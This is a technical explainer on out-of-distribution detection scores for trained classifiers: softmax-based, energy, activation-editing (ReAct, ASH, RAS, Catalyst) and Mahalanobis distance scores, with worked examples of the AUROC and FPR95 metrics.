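# Score-based out-of-distribution detectors: distance, probability and reconstruction-error scores with fixed thresholds

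## What an out-of-distribution detector does

An out-of-distribution detector checks the inputs to a trained model. For each input, it computes a single score that measures how well the input fits the model's training data, and it flags the input if the score falls below a threshold fixed beforehand. A flag gives the surrounding system a reason to hold back the model's answer, for example by handing the case to a person, but it does not supply the right answer.

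Classifiers need such a check because they assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. Its probabilities for the two animals must add up to 100%, but neither has to be close to 50%. If the airplane happens to share some feature that separated cats from dogs in training, the network may name one of the animals with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in that paper, according to the survey *A Unified Survey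 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Taken literally, this definition is too broad to be useful, since almost every deployed model meets inputs that differ a little from its training data. Researchers therefore distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as airplanes for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes how the known classes look, as in a blurred photograph of a dog or a cartoon of a cat.

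Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most work on OOD detection looks for semantic shift. In most tests, an OOD input is one whose class was absent from training. A good classifier should still recognize a blurred dog, but it has no correct label for an airplane if it was never trained on that class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues add that in medical imaging, a cautious developer may want the model to reject anything that departs from the training data, including blurred images.

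*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs nearly 40 detection methods on the same tests, formally defines a distribution as OOD if it hardly overlaps with the training distribution. More precisely, for any share below 100%, there must be a region that contains more than that share of the new distribution and a vanishingly small part of the training distribution. This region is in the joint space of inputs and labels. Photographs of a new class therefore always meet the definition, because their label never occurs in training, but the detector receives only the photographs, which may closely resemble those of the old classes.

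The terms near-OOD and far-OOD describe this resemblance. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects as near-OOD inputs, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD inputs. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Neither approach is easy to apply to ImageNet-1K, a much larger set whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any new class resembles one of them. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet thus means roughly "hard for the detectors of 2023", and poor results on those sets are partly a consequence of how the sets were chosen.

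Readers often confuse OOD detection with anomaly detection and open-set recognition. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a detector of things that are not hot dogs does not need to tell French hot dogs from American ones. An OOD detector is usually added to a classifier with several classes and must not reduce its accuracy on them. An anomaly may also be a rare but genuine case from the training distribution. Conversely, Zhang and Wischik (2022) stress in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that inputs from another distribution need not be outliers. Open-set recognition is the same task for most purposes, but its tests split one dataset by class, while OOD tests bring in separate datasets.

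Detecting misclassifications is a separate task from detecting OOD inputs, although the same score is often used for both. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether the classifier will get an example wrong from detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution. Labelling a dog "cat" is an error on an ID input, whereas the airplane is OOD whichever label it receives.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that avoiding errors and detecting OOD inputs call for different scores even in theory. To avoid errors, a system should withhold its answer where the expected loss is high, which depends on the labels. The ideal OOD score depends only on how probable the input is under each distribution. They also tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images, each with about fifty human labels, and ranked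 the methods by how well they located avoidable error, meaning the classifier's loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. The rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by OOD detection, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation, was only 0.18 for near-OOD inputs and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs. A method's success at finding avoidable errors is therefore weak evidence that it will detect OOD inputs.

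### Where each score comes from

Suppose the airplane enters the cat-dog network. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, the features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

p(cat | x) = e^(cat logit) / (e^(cat logit) + e^(dog logit))

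If a classifier's logits are 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 73%. Raising the cat logit to 4 increases that probability to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence of classifiers to the exponential in the softmax, since small additions to the logits produce large changes in the probabilities. Logits of −6 and −9 also give 95%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between logits. A score computed from the logits can therefore use their overall level, which is lost when the score is computed from the probabilities.

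Yang and colleagues sort detection methods into four groups, and the grouping works for scores too.

| Kind of score | Raw material | Simple example | Needed besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier output | Logits or softmax probabilities | The largest softmax probability | Nothing |
| Distance | Features | Minus the distance to the nearest class average | Features of ID data |
| Density | Usually the input itself | Logarithm of the estimated density of the input | A model of the ID density |
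| Reconstruction error | The input and a rebuilt copy of it | Minus the difference between the two | A network that has learned to rebuild ID inputs |

The minus signs ensure that a higher score always means "more like the training data". The groups overlap. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that some OOD inputs are easy to identify from the features but hard to distinguish from the logits, while for others the reverse is true, so they combined both sources in a single score.

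The phrase "probability score" can mean either p(y | x), a classifier's estimate of the probability of class y given the input x, or p(x), a density model's estimate of how probable the input itself is. A sharp photograph of an animal that could pass for a cat or a dog has class probabilities near 50%, but it is an ordinary pet photograph, so p(x) need not be low. Given a picture of an airplane, the classifier may put 95% on "cat" even though such pictures never occur among photographs of cats and dogs. Class probabilities add up to 100% for every input, so they don't directly measure how common the input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless showed that p(y | x) is useful for OOD detection in practice. Li and colleagues dispute that a classifier trained only on the ID classes can provide the information OOD detection requires.

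### Post-hoc and training-based methods

A post-hoc detector uses an already trained model without changing its weights. A training-based method changes how the model is trained to make ID and OOD inputs easier to separate. For example, it may add outliers to the training data and train the model to give every class equal probability on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction with the terms "training-agnostic" and "training-driven".

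Post-hoc methods are often the obvious choice for a large pretrained model, because retraining is expensive and an organisation that merely uses the model may have neither the computing power nor the original data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of how training recipes affect detectors, gives two further reasons to prefer post-hoc methods: they work with any model and they preserve its performance on ID inputs. Preserving performance matters a good deal to anyone who has already tested and approved a model. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early post-hoc proposal, explicitly required that the network's predictions for ID images stay the same.

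*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-hoc scores that need only the model's response to the new input from those that need a calibration step first. The largest softmax probability is available as soon as the model runs. A distance to class averages requires someone to first pass ID data through the model and store the averages. If the model later changes, those averages go out of date.

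Post-hoc methods also cannot repair errors from training, as Gupta and colleagues note. If the cat-dog network maps an airplane and a cat to identical features, every score computed from the features, the logits or the softmax will be the same for both.

### The decision rule and its two usual measures

A detector with a score S(x) and a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) flags x as OOD if S(x) is below τ and accepts it otherwise. Raising τ catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID inputs by mistake. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the threshold as setting the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Choosing τ for a real system is a separate problem. To compare detectors, researchers mostly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95, which can be explained with a toy list of ten scores.

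| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correctly accepted ID inputs against the share of wrongly accepted OOD inputs as τ moves over its whole range. This area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The list contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The three highest ID scores each exceed all five OOD scores, 0.70 exceeds four and 0.40 exceeds two. The ID score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% means perfect separation.

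FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, meaning the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when τ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. *Catalyst* (2026), a recent post-hoc method, uses this measure. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all five to reach 95%, so τ has to drop to 0.40. The detector then also accepts three of the five OOD inputs (0.75, 0.60 and 0.50), so FPR95 is 60%.

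The same detector can look quite different under AUROC and FPR95. In this example, if the low-scoring ID input scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92% and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all of them.

Papers also use different conventions, so their FPR95 values may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues let a high score mean OOD and treat OOD as the positive class. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy list this is 40%, because catching all five OOD inputs also flags the ID inputs at 0.70 and 0.40. AUROC is the same under either convention.

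Both figures measure how well the scores rank inputs, not whether the score values themselves are believable. The digit classifier's average confidence on noise was 91%, but it still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because most real digits received even higher confidence. Neither figure reflects how common OOD inputs are in use. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which varies with the proportion of each kind of input in the test.

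### The best possible score

If a developer knew exactly the density of ID inputs, p_ID(x), and the density of OOD inputs, p_OOD(x), the best score would be the ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x). In a lemma published in 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules that wrongly flag a given share of ID inputs, flagging x when this ratio is large catches the largest share of OOD inputs.

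Flagging a small region of possible inputs produces false alarms in proportion to p_ID and correct detections in proportion to p_OOD. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector therefore catches the most out-of-distribution inputs by flagging the regions with the highest ratio p_OOD/p_ID first.

Since the result holds for every budget, no other score does better at any threshold. The ratio therefore optimises both AUROC and FPR95, as Paplhám and colleagues point out. *FLatS* (2023), which builds a detector on such ratios, includes a short proof for AUROC. Both metrics depend only on how the score ranks inputs, so any function that preserves the order of the ratio is equally good. When higher scores mean more like the training data, the ideal score is the inverse ratio, p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x), or its logarithm.

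The ideal score depends on p_OOD, which the developer doesn't know when building the detector. For example, suppose ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If OOD inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the logarithm of the ideal score is 4.5 − 3x. The best detector then flags large numbers but accepts −5, even though ID inputs are almost never that low. If the OOD mean is −3 instead, the logarithm of the ideal score is 4.5 + 3x, which reverses the ranking of inputs, so no single score is best in both cases.

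In practice, developers use a substitute for p_OOD. The simplest is a constant, which treats OOD inputs as spread evenly over all possible inputs. The ratio then reduces to the density score p_ID(x), which in the example flags numbers far from 0 on either side. Zhang and Wischik trace this choice to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on novelty detection, and note that it has performed poorly with deep generative models.

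Another option is to collect real outliers. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the ratio directly, without estimating either density separately, by modelling whether a feature vector comes from the ID data or from a proxy set of outliers. The optimality guarantee then applies to the proxy outliers, and to inputs encountered in use only to the extent that they resemble the proxy set.

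A score that doesn't explicitly use a stand-in for the OOD density still implies one. Zhang and Wischik show this for entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. Flagging inputs with high entropy is equivalent to a ratio test in which p_OOD is the ID density reweighted towards high-entropy inputs. This stand-in gives little weight to an airplane that the cat-dog network confidently labels "cat".

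## Scores from the classifier's own outputs

A classifier already computes logits and softmax probabilities for every input, so the first detectors for deep networks used them as scores. Later methods modified the previous layer's features before the network converted them to logits.

### Scores from the softmax probabilities

The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability of the predicted class:

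S(x) = max over all classes y of p(y | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. It separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, even though the classifier's average confidence on the scenes was 72%. The score did worse on unfamiliar text that resembled the training data. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects, it separated those subjects from five new ones with an AUROC of only 75%. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of 61%.

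MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a classifier gives one image 50% for each of two classes, and gives another image 50% for one class and 5% for each of ten others. MSP is 0.5 for both. Entropy tells them apart because it uses all the probabilities:

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The classifier's output has an entropy of 0.69 for the first image and 1.84 for the second. High entropy means the classifier is uncertain, so the score is the negative of the entropy.

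In practice this extra information has made little difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax probabilities from equal probabilities, which ranks inputs exactly as minus the entropy does, and got results close to those of MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant advantage for entropy on ordinary, overconfident networks, which put nearly all the probability on one class and leave little to spread over the others. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with the usual training loss, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 86.2% for entropy and 86.1% for MSP on near-OOD images, and 88.4% and 88.2% on pictures of house numbers.

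GEN, short for generalized entropy, replaces the entropy formula with one that reacts more strongly to small departures from certainty. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the definition:

GEN(x) = −Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ, summed over the M most probable classes

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.99 contributes 0.63 to the sum and a class with probability 0.999 contributes 0.50. With γ = 1, the contributions would be 0.0099 and 0.0010, which are almost the same. A small γ therefore spreads out the scores of inputs on which the network is nearly certain. It also inflates tiny probabilities. A class with a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 when γ = 0.1, and 900 such classes would outweigh the rest of the sum, so GEN includes only the top M classes.

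### Temperature scaling and ODIN

ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced in 2017, keeps the maximum softmax probability but changes how the network arrives at it. The first change is temperature scaling. ODIN divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p(y | x; T) = e^(f_y / T) / Σ e^(f_k / T)

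Here f_y is the logit of class y, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax.

At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the second-highest. For example, a photograph of a dog with logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and −4 for truck has a top probability of 95.2%, as does an OOD image with logits of 5, 1.31 and 1.31. At T = 10, the top probability is 46.6% for the dog and 42.0% for the OOD image. For large T, the score ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and all the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3.69 for the OOD image.

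Temperature scaling helps if real ID images resemble the dog in the example, and the ODIN experiments suggest that they do. Some trained classes look alike and others look very different, so the lower logits of an ID image tend to be far apart. The lower logits of OOD images were closer together. Raising T above 100 added little further benefit.

ODIN's second change is to move every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability, and then score the altered image. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the top probability rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its rates of change with respect to the pixels. This sum tended to be larger for ID images, so their scores rose more.

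ODIN reduced FPR95 for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the OOD inputs were cropped images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet and from 38.9% to 23.4% with a Wide ResNet. The gain was much smaller when the OOD images were close to the training data. For a DenseNet trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar but harder dataset, with the other 20 classes as OOD inputs, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

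These results also depended on information a developer would not normally have, because the researchers chose T and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images from that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images appeared unimportant, but their main results come from detectors tuned to the dataset they were tested on. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later removed the need for OOD data in the search for ε.

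### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP, entropy, GEN and temperature scaling lose the logits' overall size, which two other scores keep.

The maximum logit score is the classifier's largest logit. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that it outperformed earlier detectors on every large-scale task they tried, including tasks with hundreds of classes. It may do better on such tasks partly because similar classes compete for probability. If a classifier gives a dog photograph a logit of 5 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for a third class, the top probability is just under 50%, even though both leading classes are dogs, while the maximum logit is still 5.

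The energy score also counts the other logits:

S(x) = log Σ e^(f_k)

This function is known as log-sum-exp. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They took the term "energy" from physics, where a low energy means a probable state. The score is minus the energy, so ID inputs should score high.

Two sets of logits, (5, 1, 0) and (3, −1, −2), show the difference between the scores. The second set is the first with 2 subtracted from every logit.

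| Score | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (3, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Minus the entropy | −0.129 | −0.129 |
| GEN (γ = 0.1, all three classes) | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 3 |
| Energy score | 5.02 | 3.02 |

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a test image from its own dataset and 0.99 on a house-number picture, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They also showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

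In the table, the energy score is barely above the maximum logit because one class dominates. The gap can be much larger when a classifier has many classes. If all 1,000 logits are 3, the energy score is 9.91. If one logit is 9 and the other 999 are 0, it is 9.12. The energy score ranks the input that fits no class above the one that clearly fits a single class, and the maximum logit ranks them the other way round.

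Liu and colleagues also argued that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs, p(x), because training lowers the energy of ID data, but the usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not guarantee this. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Adding 100 to every logit of a training image raises its energy score by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged. Two networks can therefore have identical losses but rank inputs differently by energy, so the case for the score has to come from experiments.

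In the 2020 experiments, replacing MSP with the energy score cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets, including textures, where it dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%. Unlike ODIN, the energy score needed no tuning, and raising the temperature made it worse. At very high temperatures, the score ranks inputs by their average logit, whether or not any class stands out.

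Logits also contain useful information besides their size. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results on four standard pairings of network and training set, and GEN, which uses only probabilities, had a slightly higher AUROC than energy on all four.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of neural network classifiers become more certain as inputs move away from anything they were trained on. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a close variant.

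Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a straight ray away from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows in proportion to α, so the top probability tends to 1.

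Suppose two logits along a ray are 2α and α. At α = 1, they are 2 and 1, and the top probability is 73%. At α = 5, they are 10 and 5, and the top probability rises to 99.3%, even though the input doesn't look any more like the first class.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by T only slows the growth of the gap between them. ODIN's change to the input already moves it toward higher confidence.

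Energy has the same weakness, and the extra information it uses, the size of the logits, is misleading here. In the example, the energy score rises from 2.3 at α = 1 to 10.0 at α = 5 and keeps growing without limit. This happens whenever at least one logit has a positive growth rate, so an input very far from the training data can receive a higher score than any training image.

The theorem means that a ReLU network cannot be assumed to have low confidence far from the training data, but it does not show that a classifier will be confident about any particular airplane. Hein and colleagues point out that it also does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and the ray has to stop. Some other designs do have low confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training points. Far from all of those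 points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues concluded that processing the softmax scores afterwards is not enough, and they changed the training instead.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling the activations

Another group of post-hoc methods edits the features before the last layer turns them into logits, and then usually computes the energy score. The individual numbers in the feature vector are called activations.

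OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally high activations, which inflate the logits. ReAct limits this effect by replacing each activation a with min(a, c), where the cap c is a percentile of the activations on ID training data. Suppose a class logit is the sum of four activations. An ID input with activations (2, 2, 1, 1) has a logit of 6, and an OOD input with (9, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 9. With a cap of 3, the ID logit is still 6 and the OOD logit falls to 3.

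The cap also stops the score from growing without limit along a ray. After clipping, ReLU activations lie between 0 and c, so the logits and the energy score are bounded. A distant input can still score above the threshold.

ASH, published in 2023, sets its cut-off at a percentile of each input's own activations, so it needs no training data to set it. It has three versions. ASH-P sets every activation below the cut-off to zero. ASH-B does the same, then replaces each remaining activation with their average. ASH-S prunes as ASH-P does, then multiplies the remaining activations by e^r, where r is the sum of all activations before pruning divided by the sum of those that remain.

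The factor e^r depends on how concentrated the activations are. If ASH-S keeps the top two of (3, 3, 2, 2), the sum falls from 10 to 6, so r is 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and the remaining activations are multiplied by 5.3. For (6, 2, 1, 1), the sum falls from 10 to 8, so r is 1.25 and the factor is 3.5. ASH-S therefore scales the remaining activations up more when the original activations are evenly spread, which improves detection if ID inputs have the more even activations.

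SCALE, a successor to ASH-S, multiplies the whole feature vector by e^r without pruning any of it. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) moves the scaling to the logits and also works without access to the training data.

These edits considerably lowered error rates on the networks they were designed for. *Catalyst* re-ran them on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. Averaged over four OOD sets, FPR95 was 64.8% for MSP, 57.5% for energy, 30.8% for ReAct, 22.8% for ASH and 21.9% for SCALE.

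### Ranked Activation Shift

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), a 2026 method, is based on an analysis of where scaling fails. The theory behind SCALE assumes that the mean activation divided by the standard deviation is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this assumption on four standard pairings of network and training set and found it false in three. In the CIFAR-10 tests, SCALE reduced the AUROC of the energy score from 90.0% to 85.2%.

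A second failure occurs in networks whose feature vectors can contain negative activations, as in many newer designs. If the activations are (3, 1, −1, −4), their sum is −1 and the top two add up to 4, so r is −0.25 and the scaling shrinks the vector instead of enlarging it. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network of this kind, ASH-S had an AUROC of 27%, meaning it ranked most pairs of ID and OOD inputs in the wrong order.

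RAS replaces the sizes of the activations and keeps only their order. It works as follows:

1. Before use, run a sample of ID data through the network, sort each input's activations by size, and average the sorted lists position by position. The result is a reference profile.
2. For a new input, replace the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second value, and so on.
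3. Compute the logits from the edited vector, and then the energy score or another score.

If the profile is (4, 2, 1) and a new input has activations (1, 9, 0), the edited vector is (2, 4, 1). This removes the extreme value of 9 but keeps the second unit the most active. The method needs no labels or tuning, and a few ID samples were enough to improve on the plain energy score.

After this step every input has the same set of activation values, so their total size can't distinguish one input from another. The energy score can differ between inputs only because different units hold the high ranks. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument for energy, which was that it preserves overall size. The size of the logits still matters under RAS, but it now reflects how well the order of the activations matches the weights of some class.

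RAS raised the energy score's AUROC in all eight combinations of network and training set that the paper tested. The gain was tiny for CIFAR-10, from 90.0% to 90.2%, and moderate for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, from 84.0% to 86.6%. It was largest on ConvNeXt-B, from 59.4% to 84.9%. RAS beat other editing methods less consistently than the paper's text suggests. It had the lowest false positive rate in seven of the eight cases but the highest AUROC in only five. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE had a higher AUROC, at 90.4%. However, the other methods had the advantage of settings tuned on held-out OOD data, which RAS does not use.

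On ImageNet, plain energy scores averaged 17.2 for ID inputs and 12.3 for OOD inputs. RAS brought these averages slightly closer, to 16.9 and 12.6. Detection still improved because the scores varied less within each group, with the standard deviation of the ID scores falling from 4.4 to 3.1. Some losses don't show up in averages over OOD sets. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, RAS raised AUROC by 2.7 points on textures but lowered it by 3.0 on house numbers.

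### Catalyst

*Catalyst*, also from 2026, uses information that is missing from the feature vector. In a convolutional network, each channel of the last convolutional layer produces a small grid, with one activation for each part of the image. The network averages each grid, and these averages are the features. For example, 2 × 2 grids with the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have an average of 1, but their maxima are 1 and 4.

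Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, clips it at a cap as ReAct does, and sums the results over all channels to get a factor γ (unrelated to the exponent in GEN). The final score is γ times an existing score such as energy. Energy scores are normally positive in these networks, so a larger γ raises the score more. The method does not change the classifier's predictions and adds less than 0.01% to the computation of a ResNet-50.

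The reported gains are large. The figures below are average FPR95 values, and "best earlier method" means the best of those re-run for the paper.

| Network and training set | Energy | Best earlier method | Catalyst with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.5% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.5% | 21.9% | 17.0% |

The paper's abstract describes these improvements as reductions of 32.87%, 27.94% and 22.25%, which are relative to the best earlier method. In percentage points, the reductions are about 6, 13 and 5.

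When γ was computed from the standard deviation or the maximum and used alone as a score, it outperformed the energy score on both the CIFAR and ImageNet tests. How strongly an input activates the network therefore seems to be a good indicator by itself of whether the input is out-of-distribution. However, RAS also improves on the energy score, even though it discards that information from the features.

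The two papers don't establish which approach is better, because their results conflict even for older methods. For CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, *Catalyst* reports that SCALE lowered the false positive rate of energy from 35.5% to 21.1%, whereas in the RAS experiments it rose from 48.2% to 71.8%. The papers used separately trained networks and different OOD sets, and the RAS averages include near-OOD images, while the main *Catalyst* results do not. In a separate *Catalyst* test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the improvement over SCALE was marginal. The paper suggests that the two sets produce very similar activations in the last layers, which would make them hard to separate using γ. *Catalyst* also covers only convolutional networks and leaves adapting the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to future work.

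## Distance scores in feature space

A distance score falls as an input's features move away from those of the training data, whereas a classifier's confidence can rise. The simplest distance score is the negative Euclidean distance from the input's features to the nearest class average. It gives every direction in feature space the same weight, although the features of a class usually spread much further in some directions than in others.

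### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD score, which takes four steps to compute:

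1. Run the training data through the network and average the features of each class c. The result is the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. This matrix records how far the features spread around their class means and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared distance to every class mean: d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
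4. Take the smallest of these distances and put a minus sign in front: S(x) = −min over c of d_c(z).

Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25), so its standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean to a point (a, b) is a²/4 + b²/0.25, which is 2.25 for (3, 0) and 9 for (0, 1.5). The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away.

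All classes share one covariance matrix because separate ones would be hard to estimate. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same covariance Σ, the log-density of z under class c is −d_c(z)/2 plus a constant. Lee and colleagues argue that the features of a softmax classifier might well have this form. Because the classes share Σ, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in z, like the logits of a network's last layer.

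Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to linear logits, but so do many other feature distributions, so linear logits do not show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was as accurate as the softmax classifier. This result supports using the estimated means and covariance to tell classes apart, but it gives little information about the outer edges of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

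In their experiments, two additions mattered at least as much as the distance itself. One changes the pixels slightly to raise the score, then scores the changed image, as ODIN does with the softmax score. The other takes a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores from several layers, with the weights learned from validation samples. The figures below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs.

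| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last-layer features only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with changed pixels | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% |

On its own, the distance did much worse than ODIN. Later researchers mostly dropped the extra layers, and the multi-layer version has not done well on standard tests. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the OpenOOD benchmark in which the multi-layer version had an average AUROC of 73.9% on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, against 89.7% for the single-layer version.

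### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score is weakest on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the weakness to the way the distance adds up over directions. Along the principal directions of the covariance matrix, the squared distance is a plain sum:

d(z) = Σ l_j² / λ_j

Here l_j is how far z lies from the mean along direction j, and λ_j is the variance in that direction. Because each term is divided by its variance, every direction contributes about 1 on average for an ID input, whether or not it helps distinguish between classes.

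Ren and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. The OOD images were clearly further out than the ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far out in all the others. Those other directions added a lot of noise to the total distance, and the AUROC was only 75.0%.

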